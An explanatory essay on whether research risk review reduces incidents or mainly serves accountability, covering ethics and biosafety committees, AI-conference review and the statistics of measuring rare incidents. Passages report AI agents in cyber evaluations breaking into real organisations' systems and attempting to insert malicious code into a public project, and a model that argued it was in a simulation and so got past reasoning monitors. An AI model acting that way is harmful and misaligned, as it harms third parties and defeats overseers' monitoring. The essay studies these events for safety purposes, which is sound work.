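# Does Risk Review of Research Reduce Incidents, or Mainly Serve Accountability?

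## Research risk review and the two purposes it serves

A risk review of research is a structured assessment of a project's hazards by someone with a say over whether or how the project proceeds. Universities and hospitals do these reviews before their staff test a treatment on volunteers or grow a dangerous virus. More recently, conferences, funders and companies have started reviewing work on artificial intelligence. An institution may want a review to make incidents rarer or milder, and to make clear who must explain themselves when one happens anyway. Usually the same committee and form must serve both purposes, and it is far from obvious that they do.

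The difference affects how a review should be designed and funded. To prevent incidents, reviewers should spend their time early in a project, while researchers can still change the plan, and someone should check the work again once it is running. If the aim is accountability, the money should go into good records, written criteria and a signature from someone with the authority to refuse approval. A funder who pays for good records and assumes they have made the laboratory safer may not discover the mistake until something goes wrong.

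An *incident* is an unplanned event during research that harmed people, property or systems, or exposed them to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a later safeguard worked. Safety bodies define these terms somewhat differently. Under ISO 45001, the international standard for managing workplace safety, an incident is called an accident if it causes injury and a near miss if it does not, according to OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia. *Investigating accidents and incidents*, from Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes accidents separately and uses "incident" only for near misses and hazardous conditions. Two institutions with the same safety record could therefore report quite different numbers of incidents.

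### What a review consists of

The paperwork varies, but most reviews include a description of the work, a list of hazards, a judgement of how likely and severe each harm is, a set of controls, and a decision to approve, change or refuse the work.

Finding the hazards takes more than reading the plan. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* advises employers to look around the workplace, talk to workers, check past accident records, and consider non-routine jobs such as cleaning and maintenance. For each hazard, the employer then works out who might be harmed and how.

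Many organisations put numbers on likelihood and severity. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies that build or buy AI systems, teams give each a score from 1 to 5 and multiply:

risk score = likelihood × impact

Likelihood is rated from 1 (below a 5% chance) to 5 (above 80%), and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The risk score is the product of the two, so a catastrophe with a 3% chance scores 5, the same as a negligible harm that is almost certain to happen. Nobody who runs a high-containment laboratory would treat those two risks alike, so the score is at best a way to sort a long list. Teams also compare each risk with the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it has agreed to accept. AI projects have little historical data for estimating likelihood, so teams have to rely partly on expert judgement.

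The next step is to choose controls. HSE tells employers to consider first whether they can remove the hazard altogether. If they can't, they can redesign the job, replace a material, reorganise the work to reduce exposure, add practical safeguards or provide protective equipment. British employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. The government toolkit lists four options: an organisation can avoid a risk, limit it, accept it or transfer it to a third party. Transfer shows how easily a review can serve one of its two purposes without the other. Moving a dangerous procedure to a more skilled laboratory may well make an accident less likely, but if the organisation transfers only the legal liability, the hazard stays where it was and a different party pays for any harm.

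The committee can approve a study, reject it, or approve it with changes. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which sets out the US rules for research on people, requires the committee to give its decision in writing. If it rejects a study, it must also explain why and give the investigator a chance to respond. Officials of the institution may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. After approval, the committee can suspend a study that departs from its requirements or has brought unexpected serious harm to participants, and it must review many of the riskier studies again at least once a year.

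### The kinds of review

*Ethics committees* review research on human participants. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in most other countries. CDC's *Effects on Research*, a short history by the US public health agency, traces the American system to the Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the health department began to require informed consent and IRB review for the studies it ran or funded. Sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a common policy in 1991. The committees assess risks to participants, but under their rules they do not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so an experiment that is safe for participants can pass even if its result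 is dangerous.

*Institutional biosafety committees* (IBCs) are local committees that review laboratory research with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources), pathogens or other biological hazards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, introduced the guidelines behind this system nearly 50 years ago and now proposes to replace them with a wider policy, according to its *Request for Comment*. Institutions must already register their committees with NIH and report changes every year, as NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) notes. The new policy would cover agents that cause disease in humans, genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants, and toxins and prions, if they carry a known or potential risk to human health.

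*Dual-use review* concerns research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. Even if the laboratory is safe, the published method may be dangerous. The University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines* records that the US government replaced its 2024 policy on such work on July 20, 2026. The new policy is called the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, whereas the old policy's title included the word "oversight".

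*Workplace risk assessment* is the most general of these regimes and covers laboratories and warehouses alike. In Britain it rests on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and on regulations made in 1999, which Carmarthenshire County Council's *Risk Assessments* cites to the council's managers. Employers can do the assessment themselves, without an outside committee, and those with five or more employees must write down the significant findings.

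*Ethics review at AI conferences* is much newer. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impacts, including its possible harms, in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares this requirement with older forms of review. NeurIPS and its two main rivals, ICML and ICLR, now use some mix of statements, checklists and "ethics flags", which reviewers can use to mark a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work. Some universities review AI research earlier, before it is funded. *ESR* (2021) describes one such process, the Ethics and Society Review. A funding programme picks the AI proposals it would like to support and passes them to a faculty panel from several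 disciplines. The panel recommends some for funding directly and asks the other applicants for further discussion.

In its safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will have in place before it goes further. The safeguards usually come in layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine measures in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. The company both writes and applies the framework, so the reviewers are colleagues of the people they review.

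Several of these regimes began after a scandal or an accident, and Tuskegee is the clearest example. Montgomery (2016), in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, treats the response to scandal as one of several stories that justify the oversight of medicine and science. He also reports a rival account of the British case, in which oversight took hold because it suited the Thatcher government's effort to weaken the old professions. Montgomery thinks ethics bodies exist partly to maintain public confidence. A committee could maintain that confidence well, at least for a while, without preventing any incidents.

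### AI-enabled research

AI-enabled research uses AI systems as tools or agents, or trains and tests AI systems. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

Suppose a biology group has an AI agent design DNA sequences and order them from a supplier. The agent is a tool, and the biosafety committee still has its usual authority over the laboratory. But the committee approved a description of what people would do, and the agent chooses many of its steps only after it starts running.

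In a *cyber evaluation*, researchers test how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, often by having an agent search a simulated network for a piece of protected data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running such evaluations in July 2026 when some of its agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and a human maintainer rejected it. The attempt was both an incident and a near miss, because a later safeguard worked. A cyber evaluation enrols no participants and handles no pathogens, so neither an IRB nor a biosafety committee would ordinarily have reason to review it.

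### How review could prevent incidents

A review might make incidents rarer or less severe in four ways: by stopping a project, changing its design, making the researchers think ahead, or deterring proposals.

Stopping a project is the bluntest way for review to prevent harm. It also prevents anyone from learning from the study, and it requires reviewers to recognise a dangerous study from its description. A refusal applies only where the reviewers have authority. An IRB's refusal holds throughout its institution, but if one AI conference rejects a paper, its authors can submit it to another, where, as Nishi and colleagues point out, a new panel may never learn of the earlier objection.

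Changing a study's design can remove some of the danger without stopping the study. HHS approval criteria require investigators to avoid exposing people to unnecessary risk and, where appropriate, to use procedures that participants are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. A researcher who needs blood, for example, might use blood the hospital was already going to draw. How much reviewers can change depends heavily on when they review the work. Prunkl and colleagues compare ethics committees and funders, which act early, with conferences, which act late. By the time a paper reaches a conference, the researchers have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Reviewers can still influence what the researchers publish or release, but it is too late to prevent accidents in the experiments already run.

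A researcher who has to write down a project's hazards may notice one and fix it before any reviewer reads the document. Prunkl and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of impact statements, because AI researchers know the limits of their own methods better than outsiders do. The exercise will do little about a hazard that nobody on the team has heard of.

Deterrence happens even earlier. A researcher who expects a refusal, or six months of correspondence, may never propose the risky version of a study. None of this appears in the committee's files, which is one of several reasons it is hard to count the incidents review has prevented. Long forms can also deter people from harmless projects, and probably do so most when the researcher has little time and no administrative help.

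### What review gives to accountability

Accountability is an arrangement in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they need only be possible.

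US biosafety committees have had to post their meeting minutes publicly since June 2025, a change that the University of Maine's *Biosafety News* announced to the university's researchers. In Bovens's terms, this is transparency, and it becomes accountability only when a specific forum can question the committee about the minutes.

Bovens also treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, so on his account approval before a project starts is closer to control. Approval contributes to accountability by producing material for later use, starting with a record. An IRB's minutes must show who attended, how many members voted each way, why the committee required changes and how it settled any dispute, and the institution must keep them for at least three years after the research ends. If a participant is hurt, investigators can use the minutes to find out whether the committee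 knew of the hazard and what it did about it.

Review can also identify who approved the research. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it. The UK Government toolkit recommends that an identifiable AI governance officer lead the risk team, and HSE tells employers to decide who will carry out each safety action and by when. A committee vote makes responsibility less clear, since every member can say that the others agreed.

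An approved plan gives investigators a standard for judging a researcher's conduct after an accident, because they can check whether she followed it. If she did, the hard questions are for the people who approved it. When there is no approved plan, a dispute over whether the researcher was careless quickly becomes a dispute over what anyone could have known.

### How the two purposes interact

Accountability can help prevention. People who expect to answer for a decision tend to anticipate criticism and adjust beforehand, as Bovens observes of public officials. An inquiry after an incident can also improve the next assessment, and HSE describes making that link as a legal duty in Britain. Sometimes one measure serves both purposes. After its July 2026 incident, AISI decided that staff must justify giving an agent internet access, which had previously been the default. Having to justify access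 makes staff think about the hazard, and a written justification gives later investigators a record of their reasoning.

The two purposes can also work against each other. If researchers expect their hazard list to turn up in an inquiry, they have a reason to list only the hazards they can answer well, and reviewers lose the information they most need. Bovens warns that too much emphasis on integrity and corruption control can produce a "proceduralism" that leaves an organisation less able to reflect on its own work. HSE tells employers, "Do not rely purely on paperwork". Prunkl and colleagues worry about a false sense of security, since a statement that omits a risk may reassure readers more than no statement would.

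Prevention can interfere with accountability too, though people mention this less often. The reviewers who do most for safety are probably those who help a research team rework its experiment. They then share responsibility for the design, so they are badly placed to judge it if somebody gets hurt.

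## How to measure whether review reduces incidents

Reviewers who help rework an experiment usually believe they made it safer. To show that they did, an institution needs a clear definition of an incident, a count of incidents, a denominator and a counterfactual. The denominator is the amount of research that could have gone wrong, measured in projects, hours worked or, for an AI system, test runs. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same projects without the review, which nobody can observe.

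*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for every part of the measurement except estimating how many incidents would have occurred without review. The analyst asks how often a particular harm occurred in a given period among people or projects that faced a particular hazard. A biosafety committee might ask how many laboratory infections occurred per year among projects that handle live pathogens. If it also counted spills, or added projects that use only harmless strains, the rate would change without any change in safety.

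The denominator can matter as much as the count. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the AI company's July 2026 search of 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations, which found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. One incident took four runs, so the rate was about two incidents, or four runs, per 100,000. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million. Reviewers of cyber evaluations should use the smaller denominator, because most of the other transcripts probably had little chance of producing a break-in.

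Anthropic had counted none of these incidents before the July search. The two victims it had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything either.

### How better reporting hides an improvement

The number of incidents in an institution's files depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of research × incidents per unit of research × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that somebody notices and records. Suppose a university introduces risk review and real incidents fall from 20 a year to 15. The review also teaches staff what to look for, so the reporting rate rises from 40% to 80%. Recorded incidents then rise by 50%, from 8 to 12, even though real incidents fell by 25%.

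A manager who knew both reporting rates could correct the counts by dividing 8 by 0.4 and 12 by 0.8, but she usually doesn't know them. If she knows only that each rate was between 40% and 80%, there were 10 to 20 real incidents before the review and 15 to 30 after it. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 5 to a rise of 20. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) states the general rule that the range of possible true effects widens as the unreported share grows.

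Something close to the invented case has happened in American hospitals. The US health department's inspector general checked hospitals' own records against an independent count, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports the results. In the first study, hospitals had missed 86% of the events in which their care harmed a patient. For patients discharged in October 2018, they missed 49%. The share of patients harmed hardly changed, from 27% to 25%. The 49% may be too low, since hospitals confirmed that they had captured only 94 of the 266 events they answered for. Even so, anyone who relied on the hospitals' records would have concluded that harm had at least doubled over a decade in which it was roughly flat.

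An independent count can reveal incidents that an institution's own reports miss. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* describes how nurses searched the records of 770 randomly chosen patients for clues such as a fall, and physicians then judged the cases they flagged. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospital staff had often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. A research institution could do a similar check on a small scale by having outsiders read a random sample of laboratory logs every year. It could then estimate its reporting rate, which is more useful than another year of unadjusted counts.

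Public databases of AI incidents have a worse version of the problem. The best known, the AI Incident Database, depends on journalism, and Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it therefore overrepresents cases that grab attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the bias shifts over time, because public interest in AI brings in more reports while individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

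California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, which provides a rare check on the database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the database month by month and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell, which they take as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more danger per mile. They may well be right, but if the true rate had not changed at all, a trend at least that steep in either direction would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.274).

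### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Even with a perfect count of incidents, researchers must estimate how many would have happened without review. Study designs differ mainly in how well they do this. A randomised trial does it best, followed by a natural experiment, a before-and-after comparison and a case study.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which projects get reviewed, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including hazards that nobody thought to measure. But the law often requires review, and few institutions would agree to waive it for half their dangerous projects. Hardly any studies, randomised or not, have measured the outcomes of ethics committee review. However, a trial can vary how much oversight projects get without removing it. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site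 monitoring*, which studied the inspectors who visit hospitals during clinical trials. They randomly assigned 213 hospital sites to heavy monitoring or to a lighter scheme that depended on each trial's risks. Sites under heavy monitoring got about twice as many visits. Independent auditors, who did not know which scheme a site had been given, then looked for serious violations.

Auditors found violations of trial rules in 996 of 1,618 patients' files, with no marked difference between the two monitoring schemes. This is good evidence that the extra visits did little to prevent violations. It doesn't show that monitoring is useless, because both groups had some, and the study left out the highest-risk trials because the two schemes would have been nearly identical there. The count also included violations that could endanger a patient along with ones that could only spoil the data.

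A natural experiment relies on some outside circumstance, unrelated to danger, that puts some projects under review and spares others. A new rule might reach one campus a year before another, for example. The researcher compares the change at the two campuses:

effect of review = (change in rate where review began) − (change in rate where it did not)

If incidents fall from 4 to 2 per 100 projects on a campus that has introduced review and from 4 to 3 on one that hasn't, the estimated effect of review is a reduction of 1 incident per 100 projects. This estimate holds only if incident rates on both campuses would have changed by the same amount without review, which evaluators can make plausible but can't prove. Assigning review by lottery gives more reliable evidence. California's workplace safety regulator once picked some of its inspections at random, which gave researchers a comparison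 nearly as good as a trial. Comparing projects on either side of a review threshold is less reliable, because a researcher who knows that projects above a certain size need approval may split hers in two to avoid review.

Before-and-after comparisons are much more common but provide much weaker evidence. Staff, equipment, the mix of projects and the reporting rate change over time. Institutions also tend to introduce review after a scandal or a bad year, and bad years are usually followed by better ones. A laboratory that averages two accidents a year and has just had six will probably have fewer next year whether or not it sets up a review committee.

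Case studies are the weakest design for estimating how many incidents review prevents, because they have no comparison group. They are still the best way to see how a review succeeded or failed. Unlike the stronger designs, they allow an investigator to find out whether the committee knew about the hazard, what it asked for, and whether anyone did it.

### Riskier projects get more review

Without randomisation, the main threat to any comparison is selection, because institutions send their most dangerous projects to the full committee and give the rest only a quick check. Suppose a university has 200 hazardous projects and 800 routine ones. Without review, 5% of the hazardous projects would have an incident. Full review cuts this to 3%, reducing the number of incidents from 10 to 6. Of the routine projects, which get only the quick check, 1% have an incident. Fully reviewed projects therefore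 have incidents three times as often as routine ones, even though review prevented 4 incidents.

Selection can also flatter review. Where review is voluntary, careful scientists may be the ones who ask for it, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. A statistic called the E-value, which *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends, gives a sense of how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

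E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If unreviewed projects have twice the incident rate of reviewed ones, E is about 3.4. To explain the whole gap, a hidden factor such as carefulness would have to be 3.4 times as common among reviewed projects and also cut the risk of an incident by a factor of 3.4. Both ratios are large, though perhaps possible for carefulness.

An institution can at least test whether it sends the right projects for closer inspection. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) matched hospital sites that had shown warning signs with sites that had not, and sent inspectors to both within four weeks. If the flagged sites are no worse than the others, the warning signs do not identify the riskier sites.

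Selection also explains why an approved project that later went wrong does not by itself show that review is useless. Where every project needs approval, every incident happens in an approved project. In the invented university, the press could run a damning story about each of the six incidents the committee failed to prevent, but not about the four it prevented, because nobody can say which projects those would have happened in. A single failure can refute a claim that review catches everything, or expose a reviewer who ignored an obvious hazard. But judging whether the committee is worth having requires the incident rate with it and an estimate of the rate without it.

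### Why rare incidents defeat most studies

Serious incidents are rare, fortunately, and this ruins most attempts to measure a change in them. The key idea is *power*, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that one study in five will miss it. They also usually test at the 5% level: if review makes no difference, they accept a 5% chance of finding one by accident. With those two choices, the number of projects needed in each group is roughly

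n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of projects that have an incident without review, and p₂ is the share that have one with review. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power.

| Incident rate without review | Incident rate with review | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
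| 1% | 0.75% | about 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

A university that starts 500 projects a year would need about 19 years to fill both groups for the second row, even if review were good enough to halve the number of incidents. A study's ability to detect an effect depends almost entirely on how many incidents it records. To detect a halving, it needs about 70 incidents across the two groups, whether they come from 9,400 projects or 94,000.

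If the university goes ahead anyway with 500 projects in each group, it should expect about 5 incidents without review and 2 or 3 with it. By the same approximation, the study's power is about 15%, so the university will most likely find no significant difference, and somebody may conclude that review does not work. If it does find a significant difference, that difference will be exaggerated by chance, because with so few projects the observed difference must be roughly twice the true one to be significant.

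Real trials need more projects still. Often they must assign whole laboratories to one group or the other, since a laboratory that learns something from one review will use it elsewhere. Projects in the same laboratory tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information, and the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of projects per laboratory and ρ measures how alike they are. Brosteanu and colleagues planned for values of ρ between 0.033 and 0.09. At 20 projects per laboratory, those values would multiply the sample by somewhere between 1.6 and 2.7.

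Workplace safety has far more data than research does, but still has trouble telling real changes from chance. American companies report recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about 100 full-time employees for a year. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed this rate with data from ten construction companies and found that 96–98% of its variation was random. If a company has one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66, so two injuries the next year would not show that the rate had changed. Estimating a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 would take about 300 million hours of work. Hallowell and colleagues advise against using the rate to judge a safety measure at all, because by the time a company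 has worked enough hours, its management approach and safety programme have usually changed too.

A record with no incidents is easy to misread because it only sets an upper limit on the true rate. If each project has a probability p of an incident, the chance that n projects all finish without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper 95% limit on the true rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when many were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. A committee that has approved 300 projects without an incident can only rule out a rate much above 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, it would still have a 22% chance of a clean record. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, it would need 3,000 projects without an incident.

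The committee may have evidence beyond its own record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the zero count with earlier knowledge, such as accident rates at similar laboratories. They warn that the cautious upper limit can backfire if used in a later decision. For instance, a funder who treated 1% as the committee's actual accident rate might spend heavily on a risk that is really one in ten thousand.

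AI researchers can get around this problem by rerunning the accident, which biologists cannot do. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the break-ins, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. By the formula above, about a dozen runs per model would be enough to detect a gap that large. The weakness is that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave on a real network.

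### What the substitutes measure

Most institutions can't wait 19 years or replay their accidents, so they count something more common and hope that it moves with the incidents.

The number of changes that reviewers require is a natural measure, since a committee that never changes anything is probably not preventing much, but the changes may be trivial. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, monitors recorded 2,961 findings over 214 visits to 43 studies at the University Hospital Basel, and 46.2% of the findings were administrative. High-risk studies tended to have fewer findings, so the count was a poor guide to risk. The number of required changes can also fall because review is working, once researchers have learned what the committee objects to and fix it before they apply. It would be more useful to count the changes that an outside expert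 thinks removed a realistic route to harm.

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so they provide more data, but they depend even more on people's willingness to report them. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, while AI in healthcare has nothing as standardised, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk*. A jump in reports after a new review is introduced may mean only that staff have started to trust it. Whether minor events predict major ones is also disputed. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injuries and deaths. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, from the trade press, cites American mining research on a very large dataset in which past injury measures did predict later deaths. Both findings could be right if small and large accidents share causes in mines but not on building sites. An institution should therefore count near misses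 that could have become the accident it fears. For example, a biosafety committee can't learn about the risk of airborne leaks by counting trips in the corridor.

In a planted-fault test, someone puts known hazards into an application and counts how many the reviewers catch. This tests reviewers directly and is the only one of these measures where the total number of hazards is known. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran its real incidents past its monitoring systems. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A good score can still mislead, because the faults are ones somebody had already thought of, reviewers may be more alert if they suspect a test, and catching a hazard on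 paper does not mean that anyone will fix it in the laboratory. Tests also usually include few faults, which makes the estimate imprecise. A committee that catches 9 out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Compliance scores measure whether people followed the procedure, for instance by filing forms on time and getting every signature. They are easy to collect, and every project produces one. They suit accountability because they show who did what was required, but their link to safety depends on whether the rules were good, and a committee could raise its score by requiring less. In the trial by Brosteanu and colleagues, the share of patients with a serious violation ranged from 18% in one clinical trial to 99% in another. The team suspected that complicated or poorly justified requirements were part of the reason.

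## Ethics committee approval of research on people

The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards, but nobody knows how many injuries they have prevented. The Food and Drug Administration and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections inspect some of these boards to see whether they follow the rules. Neither agency has assessed how well the boards protect people, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

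### From submission to continuing review

An investigator first sends the committee a protocol (the written plan of the study), the consent form and related documents. Someone then decides how much review the study needs. Some studies, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt, though federal guidance advises against letting the investigator decide this. A study with "minimal risk", meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine medical examination, can often get an expedited review by one experienced member. Riskier studies and trials of experimental drugs go to the full committee, which has at least five members. A majority of them, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to discuss the study.

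Before approving a study, the board must find that the investigator will minimise risk, select participants fairly and tell people enough to decide whether to take part. The investigator can then enrol participants, but must report unexpected problems, get the board's approval before changing the study plan and, for riskier studies, have the board review the study again each year.

Several of these steps could prevent an injury. Sorting matters because a dangerous study wrongly marked as minimal risk gets one reader instead of a full board. The board can lower a dose, exclude people with heart disease or add a wait between participants. Prompt reports can stop a study after the first person falls ill, whereas yearly review comes too late for a study that hurts people in its first week. The consent form lets people refuse a risk, which is valuable in itself, but it doesn't make the procedure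 safer for those who accept.

Committees seem to spend much of their effort on the consent form. Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites their study as evidence of a flawed system. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Among reviews of studies above minimal risk, 21% did not address ways to minimise the risk, and half did not compare risks with benefits. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because members have little reason to discuss a part of the plan that already satisfies them. But minimising risk is the part of a review most likely to prevent an injury, and a participant might reasonably expect the committee to discuss it every time.

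### What researchers have measured

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American committees. The studies covered topics such as membership, review times and disagreements between committees, but none evaluated whether the committees protected participants effectively.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) searched more widely and found no controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise, among 198 papers from around the world. Of these papers, 147 examined administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. Two followed committees' work over time. In one, Denham and colleagues traced the projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978, and found that 43% had finished, 20% had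 been abandoned and 3% were suspended. A study of harm would need similar follow-up and a count of injured participants.

Official bodies have long called for ways to measure how well ethics committees work. The health department's inspector general recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission asked for something similar in 2011. GAO repeated the request in 2023, telling the department to gather experts, examine possible measures and adopt any that were suitable. That October, the department's advisory committee on research protections replied that it should rely on inspections, accreditation and training for the time being, while acknowledging that these are only proxies for effectiveness (SACHRP, 2023). Inspections are also sparse. OHRP averaged seven a year from 2010 to 2021, which is less than 1% of the committees it oversees, and the FDA averaged 133.

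In October 2024 the two agencies held a public meeting on four ways to measure effectiveness, which OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises:

- **Audits after approval** check whether researchers follow the approved plan. Rachel Lally, who oversees research compliance at Penn State University, thought they could probably help, given enough money.
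- **Accreditation and peer review** send outside professionals to examine a committee's procedures. In a survey of accredited organisations, 73% of respondents thought accreditation strengthened the protection of participants, but only 103 of 253 administrators replied, and all of them worked for organisations that had chosen to be accredited.
- **Participants' experience** would use surveys or interviews to find out, among other things, whether people came to harm.
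- **The quality of deliberation** would mean studying how members reach decisions and whose expertise they take seriously.

Luke Gelinas, who chairs reviews at a commercial IRB, objected to judging a committee by harm to participants, because luck affects whether anyone is hurt, however careful the committee was. He would instead ask whether the committee's approval was justified given the information it had. His objection is strong for a single study or a small committee. Across thousands of studies, however, much of the luck should average out, so harm could still be a useful measure for the system as a whole, although rare harms need very large samples.

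GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented, although the department "did not implement new approaches at this time".

No outcome study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 either. *A comparison of institutional review board models and study efficiency* (Kohlmann, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the efficiency of different ways of organising review. Research reported in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* in July 2025 suggests that many committees overlook their duty to check whether a trial can answer its question. This matters for protection because a useless trial exposes people to risk for nothing, but the finding concerns what committees do, not what happens to participants. In July 2026 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures was still urging Congress to have the health department include patient protection in its standard of effectiveness.

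### Why the gap persists

Resnik (2015) argues in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* that more research on staffing, review times or consistency won't show whether ethics committees are effective unless it also collects data on participants' welfare and rights. He suggests randomised trials or prospective cohort studies. In a cohort study, researchers would choose a set of committees or projects, follow them over time and record what happened to the participants.

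The law makes it difficult to run a trial comparing the required ethics review with an alternative. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in IRB Advisor's *Consortium Pushes for Evidence-Based Research Oversight* that an institution that tried an alternative could break the rules. A trial that varies only the amount of oversight, like the hospital monitoring trial by Brosteanu and colleagues, avoids this problem but doesn't show how valuable the basic review is. A cohort study also avoids it, but has no comparison group if every project had the same review.

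Measurement is the other obstacle. *"We Measure What We Can Measure"* (Lynch, Eriksen and Clapp, 2022) examined how people in the field define IRB quality. Regulatory compliance is easy to check, as Lynch told IRB Advisor, but it shows only that people followed the regulations. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) had made much the same complaint about audits and accreditation. SACHRP's definition of an effective IRB, borrowed from the 2022 study, describes well-trained members who deliberate carefully and support researchers without burdening them too much. A committee could fully meet that description and still miss a fatal hazard.

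Committee members face the same difficulty when they judge their own work. *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* reports what members said when asked how they know they have done a good job. Of 47 coded references in their answers, 15 concerned feedback from researchers and others, and only three mentioned a scarcity of research disasters.

Data would be hard to find even for someone with the money and legal permission for a study. When federal agencies revised the rules for research on people, they considered a central database of adverse events, meaning any medical problems participants have during a study, whether or not the study caused them. OHRP officials thought it might allow comparisons between committees. The agencies dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be valid, since they would come from such different studies. Counts of the protocols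 each committee reviews, which are needed to calculate incident rates, are also poor. GAO found that an organisation with eight boards had reported their combined total for each board, which multiplied its apparent workload by eight.

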